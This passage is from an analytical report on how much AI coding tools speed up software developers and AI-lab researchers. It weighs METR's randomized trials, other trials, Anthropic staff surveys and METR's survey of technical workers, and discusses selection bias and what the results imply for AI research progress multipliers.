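T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, which stands in for difficulty. ε is everything else that affected the time. The ratio of the time with AI to the time without it is e^β, which came to 1.19, a 19% increase. In the raw averages, the AI tasks took 34% longer, but by chance they were also slightly harder: developers had expected them to take 116 minutes without AI, against 106 for the rest. Becker and colleagues report the smaller figure, and the gap between the two gives an idea of how much chance can affect a trial of this size.

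The table puts all four results on the scale of speed factors, where 1x means no effect.

| Trial | Tools | People and work | Speed factor (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | GitHub Copilot, 2022 | 95 freelancers, one toy program | 2.26x (1.27x to 9.1x) |
| Cui and colleagues | GitHub Copilot, 2022–23 | 4,867 company developers, ordinary work | 1.26x, from output (1.06x to 1.46x) |
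| Paradis and colleagues | Google's in-house features, 2024 | 96 engineers, one set task | 1.27x (0.97x to 1.67x) |
| Becker and colleagues | Mainly Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | 16 open-source developers, 246 of their own tasks | 0.84x (0.72x to 0.98x) |

The trial with the best tools was the one in which AI slowed developers down, so the differences between the trials' results must come largely from the developers and their tasks. The slowdown still surprised nearly everyone, including the developers in that trial.

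### Believing in a speedup that did not happen

Before randomization, the developers' forecasts implied that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the study, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%, equivalent to working at 1.25x speed. Their measured speed was 0.84x, so they overestimated the effect of AI on their speed by almost half.

Outside experts' predictions were no more accurate. The researchers described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine learning specialists and offered them money for accurate predictions. The economists expected tasks to take 39% less time with AI, and the machine learning specialists, some of whom worked at leading AI companies, expected 38% less.

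The developers misjudged AI's overall effect on their speed, but their forecasts correlated well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). They also had some idea of where AI would help. AI did not slow them down on the tasks for which they forecast the largest time savings (a third or more).

Self-reported speedups can't all be discounted by the same amount, because some are too low. Peng and colleagues found that freelancers who used Copilot estimated an average gain of 35%, well below the measured gain. Freelancers without Copilot, who had only watched a one-minute demonstration, gave the same average estimate of how much it would have helped them, so using the tool for an hour seems to have taught people little about how much time it saved.

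One reason may be that developers do each task only once, either with or without AI, so they can't tell from a single task whether AI helped. One participant in METR's trial maintains jsdom, a project that reproduces most of a web browser in JavaScript. He spent over four hours with AI on a performance problem that he had expected to take 30 minutes. He wondered whether METR's random assignment had been unlucky, but his forecasts for tasks without AI were also wrong, and one bug fix took him 6 minutes instead of the 20 he had forecast. He found repetitive jobs more engaging with an agent, because getting it to do everything became a sort of game, but he doubted that it made them faster.

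### Where the time went

Because the developers were free to ignore AI, having access to it should have slowed them only if they misjudged the tools or wanted something other than speed. Becker and colleagues think the developers' optimism about AI led them to overuse it. Some developers also found that the work took less effort with AI, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study ended. They may have been willing to work more slowly to make the work easier, although others noticed no difference in effort.

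Research staff watched 143 hours of the screen recordings and labelled what each developer was doing, to within about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output. They were also idle somewhat more often. Waiting took about 4% of their time on AI tasks, and reviewing and cleaning up the AI's work took about 9%.

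Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes Cursor generated, and 56% reported often having to make major corrections to AI code. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded the changes and solved it without AI.

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and inconclusive evidence on the other ten. The five are over-optimism about the AI, its unreliability, the size of the projects, the developers' familiarity with them, and knowledge that nobody had written down. For example, one developer knew that an odd-looking line had to stay because older software depended on it. The model lacked this information, and explaining every such case takes time.

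Developers also lost more time using AI on the kinds of task they knew best, because they already did these well without it. AI could help a lot with unfamiliar tasks. One developer who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change) thought it had saved him three hours. Becker and colleagues warn that the subgroups are too small for these comparisons to be conclusive.

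The jsdom maintainer's experience fits their explanation. He asked the agent to write large numbers of tests, and it kept breaking conventions that it could have copied from neighbouring files. After he refined his instructions, it would produce three or four good tests in a row, then go wrong again, and he had to restart it. He also expected language models to be good at turning web standards into code, since the standards are practically code already, but the models tended to work from outdated versions of them. Google's Gemini kept adding a constant that was not in the relevant standard, with a made-up value. He had to check everything because these mistakes mattered more in a project of a million lines than they would have in a throwaway one.

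### Could the design have produced the slowdown?

Errors in self-reported times probably don't explain the slowdown. On the tasks with usable recordings, it was 25% based on the recordings' length and 24% based on the developers' own reports. Becker and colleagues also tried extreme assumptions about the roughly one task in eight that nobody had reviewed by the end of the study. They added an hour of post-review work to these tasks in one condition and none in the other, then did the reverse, and got slowdowns of 14% and 23%.

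Developers appear to have rarely cheated, since the researchers found 3 cases of AI use in 54 labelled recordings where it was forbidden. Developers did not use AI in about a sixth of the recordings where it was allowed, which if anything would hide part of its effect. The unfamiliar editor did not explain the result either, since developers who used comparable editors under both conditions were 24% slower with AI. Some developers did not finish all their tasks, but those who did were 21% slower with AI.

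The researchers could not check whether developers, who chose the order of their tasks, saved one kind for when they were tired. Developers might also have done more within each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code on AI tasks, relative to the forecast length of the task, although a difference of that size could be chance. If the extra code was useful, the time comparison understates the benefit of AI. But if larger tasks explained the slowdown, developers who thought AI had enlarged their tasks should have been slowed down more than those who did not, and they were slowed down less.

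### Sixteen developers, and how well they used the tools

The trial's comparison depends mostly on the 246 tasks that were randomized. The small sample of 16 developers, which critics often raise first, matters more for whether the result holds for other developers. When Becker and colleagues allowed for chance in which developers took part, the confidence interval became somewhat wider. The original interval only just excluded zero, so the evidence for a slowdown is not very strong. The evidence against a large speedup is much stronger. Even an interval twice as wide on the regression's logarithmic scale would rule out speedups above about 1.15x.

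Another common objection is that the developers had too little practice. Before the study, 93% had used tools such as ChatGPT, but only 44% had used Cursor. METR gave each developer a short training session and later sent tips to those who were missing useful features. Previous Cursor users were slowed about as much as the others, and leaving out each developer's first eight AI tasks made little difference. The jsdom maintainer, whose employer barred him from using such tools at work, also doubted that inexperience explained much of the slowdown, because he found the agent easy to learn.

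The only developer who reported more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that practice might help. After the paper appeared, another participant, who had been slower with AI, told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. With both counted, the estimated speedup for experienced users is roughly zero. Much longer practice might still help, but two people are too few to tell.

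The models were close to the best then available. Goedecke, a software engineer who often criticises studies of AI, praised the trial for this in *METR's AI productivity study is really good*, because many other studies still tested GPT-4o or even GPT-3.5. But developers finished most of the tasks in February and March 2025, before the release of Claude 4 Opus. They also used little computing power for each request, usually a few thousand tokens (word fragments) of output. Running many attempts and picking the best might have worked better. The jsdom maintainer saw more promise in giving separate tasks to several agents at once and reviewing their work in turn, so that a stuck agent would not hold him up. He worked on one task at a time during the trial, so it did not test this approach.

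Developers who depend on AI may not want to join a trial that makes them give it up for half of their tasks, even at $150 an hour. No developer gave this reason during recruitment, but one said after the study that he would probably not take part again because of it. The problem grew worse in a follow-up trial that METR started in August 2025, and METR concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that the trial's data were an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI.

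Becker and colleagues agree with their critics that the mature code and high standards helped cause the slowdown, and they think AI may well speed up small new projects or work in unfamiliar code. METR had worried that people would misinterpret the surprising results, and its paper (METR, 2025) lists several conclusions that readers should not draw. One is that AI does not speed up most software developers.

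### From open-source maintainers to AI laboratories

If staff at AI labs had got the same result in early 2025, and coding had taken half of their time before they used AI, Greenblatt's formula would turn the coding uplift of 0.84x into a progress multiplier of about 0.95, meaning slightly slower research than without AI. The 1.25x speed at which the developers believed they worked would have given a multiplier of about 1.06, and the machine learning specialists' forecast would have given at most 1.14. The 2.26x from the toy web server, the most favourable result in any of the four trials, would have given at most 1.25.

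These figures suggest that, with about a year to go, almost all of the speedup AI 2027 assumed for early 2026 still had to arrive. They don't refute the assumed multiplier of 1.5, because AI 2027 attributes it to a later, better model. The scenario's authors later took the trial into account when they revised their starting point.

A laboratory's staff may well have gained more than the open-source maintainers did, because much research code is new, short and meant for a single experiment. A researcher writing a quick script to plot results doesn't have to satisfy reviewers or follow long-standing conventions. Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core of a task from these projects but left out documentation and important tests, or broke the formatting rules. Maintainers have to fix these problems before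 the code is accepted, but the core may be enough for a one-off experiment.

Researchers also try unfamiliar methods and libraries more often than maintainers do, and AI seemed to help most with unfamiliar tasks. Because METR's developers listed their tasks in advance, the trial left out the extra work that people take on only once AI makes it easy.

On the other hand, an AI company also has large, long-lived code for training and running its models, where a mistake can waste a lot of computing time. The engineers who maintain it know it well and have reason to be careful, much like METR's participants. At least 40 of the trial's 246 tasks came from machine learning projects, including GPT-NeoX (software for training language models), but that is too few to reliably estimate the effect on such tasks separately.

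Neither side of this comparison has been quantified. Nobody in the four trials was writing new research code at an AI laboratory, so the size of the difference is a guess. Asking researchers is much easier than running a trial, but the developers in METR's trial thought AI tools had sped them up when the tools had slowed them down, even after weeks of use.

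## The late-2025 trial and the problem of selection

METR began a second trial in August 2025. By then, many open-source programmers had switched to agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR kept the design of its first trial, randomly choosing which of the developers' own tasks they could use AI for.

The new trial was larger, with 57 developers working on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories (a repository holds a project's code). Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. METR recruited the other 47 from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller, newer and less mature. The developers were still experienced, with a median of ten years. METR paid them $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial.

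METR (2026) published the results in February. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time on their tasks and the new recruits took 4% less. The table converts these figures to speed factors and lists them beside the 19% slowdown from the first trial.

| Group | Change in time with AI (confidence interval) | Speed factor |
|---|---|---|
| 16 developers, early 2025 | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 0.84x (0.72x to 0.98x) |
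| 10 returning developers, late 2025 | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 1.22x (0.92x to 1.61x) |
| 47 new recruits, late 2025 | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 1.04x (0.92x to 1.18x) |

Both of the late-2025 intervals include 1x, so AI may have made no difference for either group. Under the central assumptions used earlier, a coding uplift of 1.22x would give a progress multiplier of about 1.05. Even 1.61x, the top of the returning developers' interval, would give only 1.12 to 1.14.

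Chance does not easily explain the difference between the returning developers' result and that of the first trial, which is a little over twice its standard error if we treat the two estimates as independent. But the ten developers who volunteered to return may not be typical of the original sixteen. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, mostly because participants said so, and calls its own data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

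### Missing tasks and missing developers

If developers withhold the tasks on which AI helps most, the measured speedup can be accurate for the tasks they submit but far too low for their work as a whole.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had withheld some tasks from the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, because being assigned to do them without AI would be too painful. The data therefore excluded these tasks, which have a speed factor of 10x.

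The 30% to 50% is a share of developers, not tasks, so someone who kept back one task in fifty counts as much as someone who kept back half. METR's impression is that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which would limit the bias in the results.

Other developers declined to take part. More developers than before said they would not want to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks of their own choosing. The trial therefore lacks data on the developers keenest to use AI. METR attributes the refusals mainly to rising expectations of AI, though it thinks the pay cut contributed. Since the pay and the tools changed together, nobody can say how much each mattered.

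Both kinds of selection probably make AI look less useful than it is, but the evidence is stronger for the tasks developers withhold. Developers in the first trial misjudged how much AI helped them overall, but they had some idea of which tasks it suited. The tasks developers now withhold are therefore likely to be ones where AI saves a lot of time. It is less clear that the most enthusiastic developers gain more than their colleagues, because people can like a tool without being faster with it.

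Some developers also left no-AI tasks unfinished, and one finished none of them. This probably makes the trial understate the benefit of AI, because METR compares only the times of finished tasks. It apparently adjusts for forecast length as in the first trial. Suppose a developer forecasts three hours for each of two no-AI tasks. One takes two hours, but the other turns out to need ten, and she gives up on it. Only the two-hour task counts, so working without AI looks faster than it was.

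Agents also made timekeeping harder, because developers often worked on something unrelated while an agent was busy. Suppose a developer hands a bug to an agent, spends 50 minutes on another project and then takes ten minutes to check the fix. If she reports an hour, AI looks slower than it was, because the bug took little more than ten minutes of her time. Reporting elapsed time in this way would hide much of the benefit of running several agents at once. If she instead reports too little of the time she spent prompting and checking, AI looks faster than it was.

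That benefit may be large. In the transcript study of seven METR staff, the person with the largest time savings averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. METR takes this as a sign that trials in which developers do one task at a time may understate what AI can do. But seven people are too few to show that running more agents caused the savings, and the additional tasks may have been less valuable.

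### Biases in the other direction

A few of the trial's problems could make AI look too good. Some developers said they now attempted different kinds of tasks that suited agents better. On such tasks the time saved tends to exceed the value gained, as it did for the researcher with her dashboards. This is compatible with developers withholding their most AI-friendly tasks, because the tasks they submitted could suit AI better than their 2021 work did but less well than their late-2025 work as a whole.

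Morale may also affect the measured speedup. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns of "resentful demoralization", in which people who know they are going without a helpful tool put in less effort, which inflates the tool's apparent effect. It also describes the opposite reaction, in which people without the tool work harder to prove they can manage, which shrinks the apparent effect. One of METR's developers compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, which sounds closer to demoralization. AI would also look better if programmers were out of practice at writing code by hand, because they would now be slower without it than they were in 2021.

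Developers also told METR that the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions, for instance in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. This could distort the comparison in either direction, depending on which condition produced better work.

On balance, METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. That seems right, though it is a judgement about the sizes of effects that nobody has measured. A reluctant or out-of-practice programmer might take 10% or 20% longer without AI, whereas AI might do a withheld task in a tenth of the time.

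### How much selection could hide

We can use METR's measure of uplift on old tasks to see how far a trial could go wrong.

Suppose that developers withhold tasks worth 40% of the hours they would work without AI, and that AI makes these tasks 3 times as fast. The rest, which enter the trial, go 1.05 times as fast, roughly as they did for the new recruits. The overall speed factor is then

1 / (0.40/3 + 0.60/1.05) = 1 / (0.133 + 0.571) = 1.42

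A trial that reported a 1.05x speedup would have missed a true speedup of about 1.4x. AI reduces 100 hours of work to about 70, and 57 of those 70 hours are spent on tasks that it barely helps with.

Both the 40% and the 3x are assumptions, so the table varies them. The 10x column uses the speedup implied by the developer who avoided 20-hour jobs.

| Share of no-AI hours withheld | Overall speed factor if AI does withheld tasks 3x as fast | If 10x as fast |
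|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.12x | 1.15x |
| 20% | 1.21x | 1.28x |
| 40% | 1.42x | 1.64x |
| 60% | 1.72x | 2.27x |

The overall speed factor depends heavily on how much work developers withhold. If AI did the withheld 40% instantly, the factor would still be only 1.75x. On the central assumptions, a progress multiplier of 1.5 requires a coding uplift of 4.4x. The speed factor could reach that only if developers withheld more than three quarters of their work, however fast AI did it. That much withholding doesn't fit METR's impression that selection affected a minority of tasks. The 1.42x in the worked example corresponds to a progress multiplier of about 1.1.

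These calculations weight each task by the time it would take without AI, but developers do more of the tasks that AI speeds up. If the withheld tasks also take up 40% of their hours now that they have AI, the uplift on their new mix of tasks is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1.05 = 1.83x. The uplift in value would then be between 1.42x and 1.83x.

However, some withheld tasks may have little value. The developer with the 20-hour jobs might never have done them by hand. One METR staff member reviewed eight pieces of code written with Claude Code. Work that person would not have done without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time needed to do it all by hand. Leaving such tasks out of a trial excludes large time savings but little useful output.

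The example also assumes that the people in the trial gain as much from AI as the people who refused to join. If those who refused gain more, the average over all developers is higher than any figure in the table based on the same assumptions.

### A reanalysis of the trial's data

The pseudonymous blogger TFD used data released by METR to look for differences that might show how large the bias is. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) first estimated a 6% time saving across the whole sample, a speed factor of 1.06x.

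TFD then split the tasks by how much time the developers had predicted, before the random draw, that AI would save. Where they expected it to save at least an hour, AI cut the time by about 12% (1.14x). On the other tasks, it cut the time by about 5% (1.05x). This is what one would expect if developers can tell which tasks suit AI, and it supports the view that withholding such tasks lowers the estimated speedup.

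The evidence is fairly thin, though. TFD gives no confidence intervals, so the difference between 5% and 12% could be chance. The one-hour threshold was also chosen to produce a large difference, after an earlier version of the analysis gave odd results. It selects long tasks as much as tasks suited to AI. A 20-hour job qualifies if the developer expects AI to save 5% of the time, but a 90-minute job doesn't, even if she expects AI to save half.

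TFD estimated a separate AI effect for each developer, using a model that pulls extreme values towards the average. The largest estimated time saving was 25%, a speedup of 1.33x.

TFD uses these results to roughly correct for selection. It assumes that half of the tasks and half of the developers are missing, that the missing tasks resemble those with large predicted savings, and that the missing developers resemble the one who gained the most. Adding the missing tasks raises the average time saving from 6% to about 10%. The same adjustment gives about 28% for developers like the one who gained the most. Averaging the two gives a saving of roughly 20%, or a 1.25x speedup. TFD uses inputs that favour large speedups and does not present the result as a best guess.

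Even with those inputs, the correction could be too small, because it extrapolates from tasks that developers were willing to risk doing by hand. If AI does the tasks they left out ten times as fast, the data contain no comparable tasks from which to estimate that speedup.

### What METR proposed instead

METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. Someone who won't give up AI for half of their work over several months might do so for a few days.

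Another option is to assign each developer to use AI on every task or on none. Nobody would then have a reason to hide particular tasks, but more people might refuse to join, since they could end up without AI. The estimates would also be noisier, because differences in skill between developers would become part of the error. In METR's two trials, those differences mostly cancelled out because each developer worked under both conditions.

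METR could also give everyone fixed tasks, as Peng and colleagues did with their toy web server, so that participants couldn't withhold any. But *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026), a study of AI-written code on GitHub, objects that assigned tasks do not show whether developers get more done in their actual work. Such a trial would still have a selection problem, because the researchers would choose the tasks and their choice can determine the result.

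The remaining proposals, which give up randomization, include testing what agents can do alone, tracking how people use AI on public projects, and writing better questionnaires. In a survey METR ran later, in 2026, the median self-reported speedup was 3x.

Transcripts of people's sessions with agents are another source of evidence, and METR tested their use in a study of seven of its staff, with 5,305 transcripts. GPT-5 read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts. The analyst compared this estimate with the time the person had spent, calculated by adding up the ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message. Each window counted once even if several agents were running, which avoids the trial's timekeeping problem.

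The weak point of the transcript method is the model's guess about how long a task would have taken without AI. METR checked these guesses against 34 human estimates and found that they were usually too long. Transcripts also contain only the tasks that people chose to give an agent, while the trial lacked many of the tasks on which an agent would have helped most. This difference in tasks partly explains why the transcripts gave speedups of 1.5x to 13x and the trial gave 1.04x to 1.22x, although the people and their work also differed.

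### Randomized results from 2026

A small trial published in June 2026 used fixed tasks and found a large speedup. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked five people to reproduce results from 20 published papers in machine learning and social science. Each person attempted ten papers, five with AI and five without, and every paper had at least one attempt of each kind. The AI was Codex running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on its extra-high thinking setting. In the sessions without AI, participants could search the web but not use generative AI or read AI search summaries.

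Sessions without AI lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with AI (p = 0.002). The true ratio is probably higher, because five of the 25 manual sessions hit a three-hour limit and none of the sessions with AI did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with AI, the agent did everything itself once the person had started it, so the length of those sessions mostly reflects how long the agent took. The person could have spent much of that time on something else, so the saving in human labour was probably even larger.

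This result may not generalise. All five participants were authors of the paper, and nobody verified that their reproductions were correct. The task also suited agents unusually well. Codex with GPT-5.4 scored between 92% and 97% on the researchers' benchmark of similar tasks. Nadgir and colleagues ran the trial partly to find out whether scores like that mean that agents help people, and in this case they did.

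Getting someone else's code to run is part of AI research, so this trial is closer to laboratory work than a trial of open-source maintainers is. If AI made all of a researcher's coding 2.11 times as fast, the progress multiplier would be 1.18 to 1.23 under the central assumptions. The trial did not cover choosing what to reproduce or deciding what the result means.

A much smaller comparison in industry found the opposite. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers* (2026) describes two days on which developers attempted set robotics tasks with and without an agent. On the first day, they finished 3 of 12 attempts within the time limit with the agent and 9 of 12 without it. Each task was attempted only twice in each condition, so differences between the developers could account for much of the gap, and the first day's results may partly reflect inexperience. They are still a reason for caution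 about applying the 2.11x to specialised work.

Timing a task can also miss difficulties that arise later. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared a coding agent with an ordinary chatbot in a study of 59 computer science students. The students with the agent were more productive but understood their code less well, which made it harder to extend afterwards. Both groups had AI, so the study can't measure the speedup over working without it. But if the same thing happens to professionals, a trial that times only the initial task will overstate how much time AI saves over the life of a project.

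A larger fixed-task trial ran from 6 July to 8 August 2026 at a big IT services firm based in India. The registration for *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* describes one day of work per employee, split into two blocks of three and a half hours with seven programming tasks each. The researchers randomly assigned participants to no AI, GitHub Copilot with a small Claude model, or Copilot with a choice of small and large Claude models. Hidden tests grade the code, and the tasks use an internal application whose source code was never online, so the models are unlikely to have been trained on it. Because it has two levels of AI, the trial can separate the benefit of a better model from the benefit of having any model, which neither of METR's trials could do.

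## Surveys of laboratory staff and other technical workers

None of the trials above tested staff at an AI laboratory. However, Anthropic asked its staff at least five times between August 2025 and the spring of 2026 how much AI helped them, and the typical answer rose from 1.25–1.5x to about 4x. In early 2026, METR asked a wider group of technical workers more careful questions and got lower answers.

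If AI multiplied a researcher's total useful output by four, Greenblatt's formula would give a progress multiplier of about 2.1, well above the 1.5 that AI 2027 assumed for early 2026. But self-reports can be badly wrong, as METR's first trial showed, and it is unclear what people mean when they say they are four times as productive.

### Anthropic's study of 132 employees

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Its most capable models at the time were Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It published the results that December in *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025). On average, staff estimated that Claude made them 50% more productive, up from 20% a year earlier. They used it in 59% of their work, up from 28%.

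In Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, staff answered "How does Claude currently affect your productivity?" by choosing a band, such as getting 40–60% more done in the same time. A 50% gain therefore means 1.5 times as much output per hour. The top band covered everything above 100%, and 14% of staff chose it, so the average depends on what number Anthropic assigned to that band. Counting these staff as 3x instead of 2x would raise the average gain by 14 percentage points.

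"Getting more done" includes work that hardly matters. Staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise, including documentation, dashboards and experiments that weren't worth doing by hand. Since Claude was involved in 59% of their work, these extra tasks made up about 16% of all their work. If we treat that as a share of output and assume that the extra tasks were worthless, the 1.5x falls to 1.26x. The real gain was probably higher, because some of the extra work was research. Anthropic's pre-training team, which does the first and largest stage of training Claude, used Claude Code mostly to build new features, and much of that work was running additional experiments.

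For almost every kind of task, staff reported spending slightly less time and producing considerably more. Some spent much more time on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to clean up code they hadn't written. The gains were smallest for design and planning. More than half of the staff could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. In AI 2027's terms, Claude mainly helped staff implement experiments and helped much less with choosing them.

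About half of the respondents answered a message in the company's Slack channels. The rest were among 207 people whom the researchers contacted directly, 31% of whom replied. People with strong views about Claude may have been more likely to respond, and respondents had to give their names while rating their employer's main product. Anthropic acknowledges both problems and warns that people may misremember how productive they were a year earlier.

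Anthropic supports the 50% figure by noting that merged pull requests per engineer rose by 67% when its engineering organisation adopted Claude Code. This is some evidence that output rose, but the count includes the extra tasks, so it is weak evidence of their value. Anthropic also argues that its staff have learned which tasks to give Claude, and that METR's first trial did not account for this skill. This argument is only partly convincing, because METR's developers could also decide when to use AI and were still slower.

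### Surveys before the release of new models

Anthropic also surveys small groups of staff before it releases a model, mainly to judge whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The company's safety policy requires additional precautions for a model that could. Anthropic publishes the results in system cards, which describe its tests of each model.

For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published in September 2025, seven researchers each spent over two hours trying the model on their own work. Six estimated their productivity boost, at 15%, 20%, 20%, 30%, 40% and about 100%, and the seventh gave no number. The median estimate is 25%, or 1.25x. Four of the seven attributed most of the boost to Claude Code rather than to the model's improvement over its predecessor.

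Two months later, Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.5 with 18 people, most of them among the company's 30 heaviest Claude Code users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for that model reports a median boost of 100% (2x) and a mean of 220% (3.2x). Half of the participants reported less than 100%, so the other half averaged at least 340% (4.4x). Most participants said they would rather lose the new model than Claude Code.

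For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic included people who were not heavy users in its survey, because heavy users' work might be unusually easy to automate. Sixteen people gave estimates from 1.3x to 8x. The median was again 2x, and the mean fell to 2.5x.

This survey also shows how easily people can misunderstand such questions. Five of the 16 respondents first answered that the model could replace an entry-level researcher, either already or after three months of improvements to its tools. Anthropic contacted all five, and each either had an easier or different standard in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic then reported the result as 0 of 16. It describes following up only these five, so it would have missed any mistakes among the eleven who said no. Similar misunderstandings could have made the productivity estimates too high or too low.

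The largest figure, about 4x, comes from a poll that Anthropic reported with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. METR describes it as a Slack poll of 130 people. The figure is the geometric mean of the answers, although Kwa calls it a median and dates it to March. A few very large answers affect a geometric mean less than they would an ordinary mean.

| Date and model | Respondents | Self-reported uplift |
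|---|---|---|
| August 2025, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 132 engineers and researchers | Mean 1.5x |
| September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 researchers, 6 of whom gave a number | Median 1.25x, range 1.15x to 2x |
| November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 staff, mostly heavy users | Median 2x, mean 3.2x |
| February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 staff from a wider range of roles | Median 2x, mean 2.5x, range 1.3x to 8x |
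| March or April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview | About 130 staff | Geometric mean about 4x |

Forecasters have extrapolated a trend from these figures, but the surveys covered different kinds of users as well as different models. Part of the rise from 1.25x to 2x in late 2025 may reflect the switch to heavy users. The switch back may have hidden some progress between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, although no participant thought that step was larger than the one before it. The rise from September to the following spring is probably too large for sampling differences to explain fully.

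Until Opus 4.5, Anthropic had a numerical test for these surveys. Anthropic would rule out that a model could automate entry-level research if fewer than half of the participants thought it could and the median boost was below 3x. Anthropic set no numerical test in advance for Opus 4.6. The 4x boost reported for Mythos Preview would have exceeded the old 3x threshold if it was a median.

### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

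Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. METR asked one question about speed and three about value.

To measure speed, METR asked people how much longer their tasks would take without AI. To measure value, it asked how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's. It also asked how many equally skilled copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of their work's value they would have produced without AI.

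The median speed gain was 3x. The median value gain was between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the question. METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3x in March 2025, reported 2x for March 2026 and expected 2.5x by March 2027.

Answers to the three value questions should be related in predictable ways. Someone who would have needed two months without AI should say that she would have produced about half the value in one. Matching her output should take more than two copies of her without AI, because parallel uplift is usually worth less than serial uplift. But the answers about months and fractions disagreed noticeably, and METR did not clearly find that people gave higher numbers for copies. Answers to the three questions were moderately correlated, so they probably contain some information, but respondents evidently weren't working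 from a precise estimate.

The sample is also far from random. METR recruited people through GitHub, university directories, its own networks and the social media site X, and only about 2% of those it emailed took part. It paid about 70% of participants an average of $200. METR removed ten responses with many contradictions, but about two thirds of all respondents gave at least one answer that it flagged as odd. A stricter or looser filter could change the median for speed.

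METR staff reported smaller value gains than any other group in the survey. They knew the results of METR's first trial well and may have corrected, or overcorrected, for them. They may also do different work, with fewer chances to switch to tasks where AI is especially valuable. METR leans towards thinking that its staff had adjusted their answers closer to the truth, but has little evidence for this. Yet seven METR staff had time savings of 1.5x to 13x in METR's transcript study about a month earlier, so people can apparently save a lot of time on the tasks they give to agents while seeing only modest gains in value.

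At the other extreme, seven people answered 10x or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could examine the public output of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains, or at least that work of such increased value did not appear in that output. Two others described agents doing things that METR doubted agents could do. Another seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspected that the gain was in quantity, not value. METR could not judge the answers of the remaining two.

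METR also tried to check the answers against what people would pay to keep AI tools. The median respondent said they would give up the equivalent of 29% of their estimated salary to keep the tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence of a large benefit, because an AI model estimated the salaries from people's employers and locations, and some respondents offered more than their entire pay. Employees also have little reason to pay for extra output that mostly benefits their employer.

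### Why speed and value differ

METR explains the gap with an example like that of the researcher and her dashboards, in which an academic uses AI to build a small website. If she takes four hours of a 40-hour week from her research to build it, and it would have taken 30 times as long by hand, the week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours without AI, a speedup of 3.9x. But if she values the website as much as five hours of research, her week is worth 41 hours of research instead of 40, a gain of 2.5%.

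If she chose sensibly, the website was worth at least the four hours of research she gave up for it. Kwa uses the same reasoning to set a minimum value for code that people would never have written by hand. Most of his colleagues are less than 25 times as fast with AI on such code, so code that would have taken an hour by hand must be worth at least 4% of an hour of their ordinary coding. Otherwise they would do better to write ordinary code. The argument fails if people write code with AI because they enjoy it, which Kwa thinks happens.

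Speedup figures can also understate AI's value. One backend engineer at Anthropic built a complex interface with Claude and said they could not have done it alone. A speedup factor makes little sense for a task that someone could not have finished without AI. The value of extra output may also not be proportional to its quantity. The tenth chart of the same data usually adds less than the first, but a few more experiments might turn an inconclusive project into a publishable one.

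METR had expected a bigger gap between the answers for speed (3x) and value (1.4–2x), given how easily examples like the website produce huge speedups. Perhaps fewer people than it supposed had changed what they work on. But METR also believes respondents commonly think in terms of speed, and some may have done so even when asked about value, which would make the value answers too high.

Anthropic asks about "productivity" in its surveys, which staff could interpret as either speed or value. METR suspects that they think about how long their current tasks would take without AI, as the academic did with her 156 hours. If so, the 4x is more comparable to METR's 3x for speed than to its 2x for value. If the value gain at Anthropic were also smaller than the speed gain by the same proportion, the 4x would correspond to a value gain of between 1.9x and 2.7x. This adjustment is crude because it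 compares medians across two quite different groups.

### Discounting the answers

People also misjudge how much AI speeds them up. Developers in METR's early-2025 trial estimated that AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but the measured figure was 0.84, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing survey answers by this factor gives a rough correction, reducing 4x to 2.7x and 2x to 1.3x.

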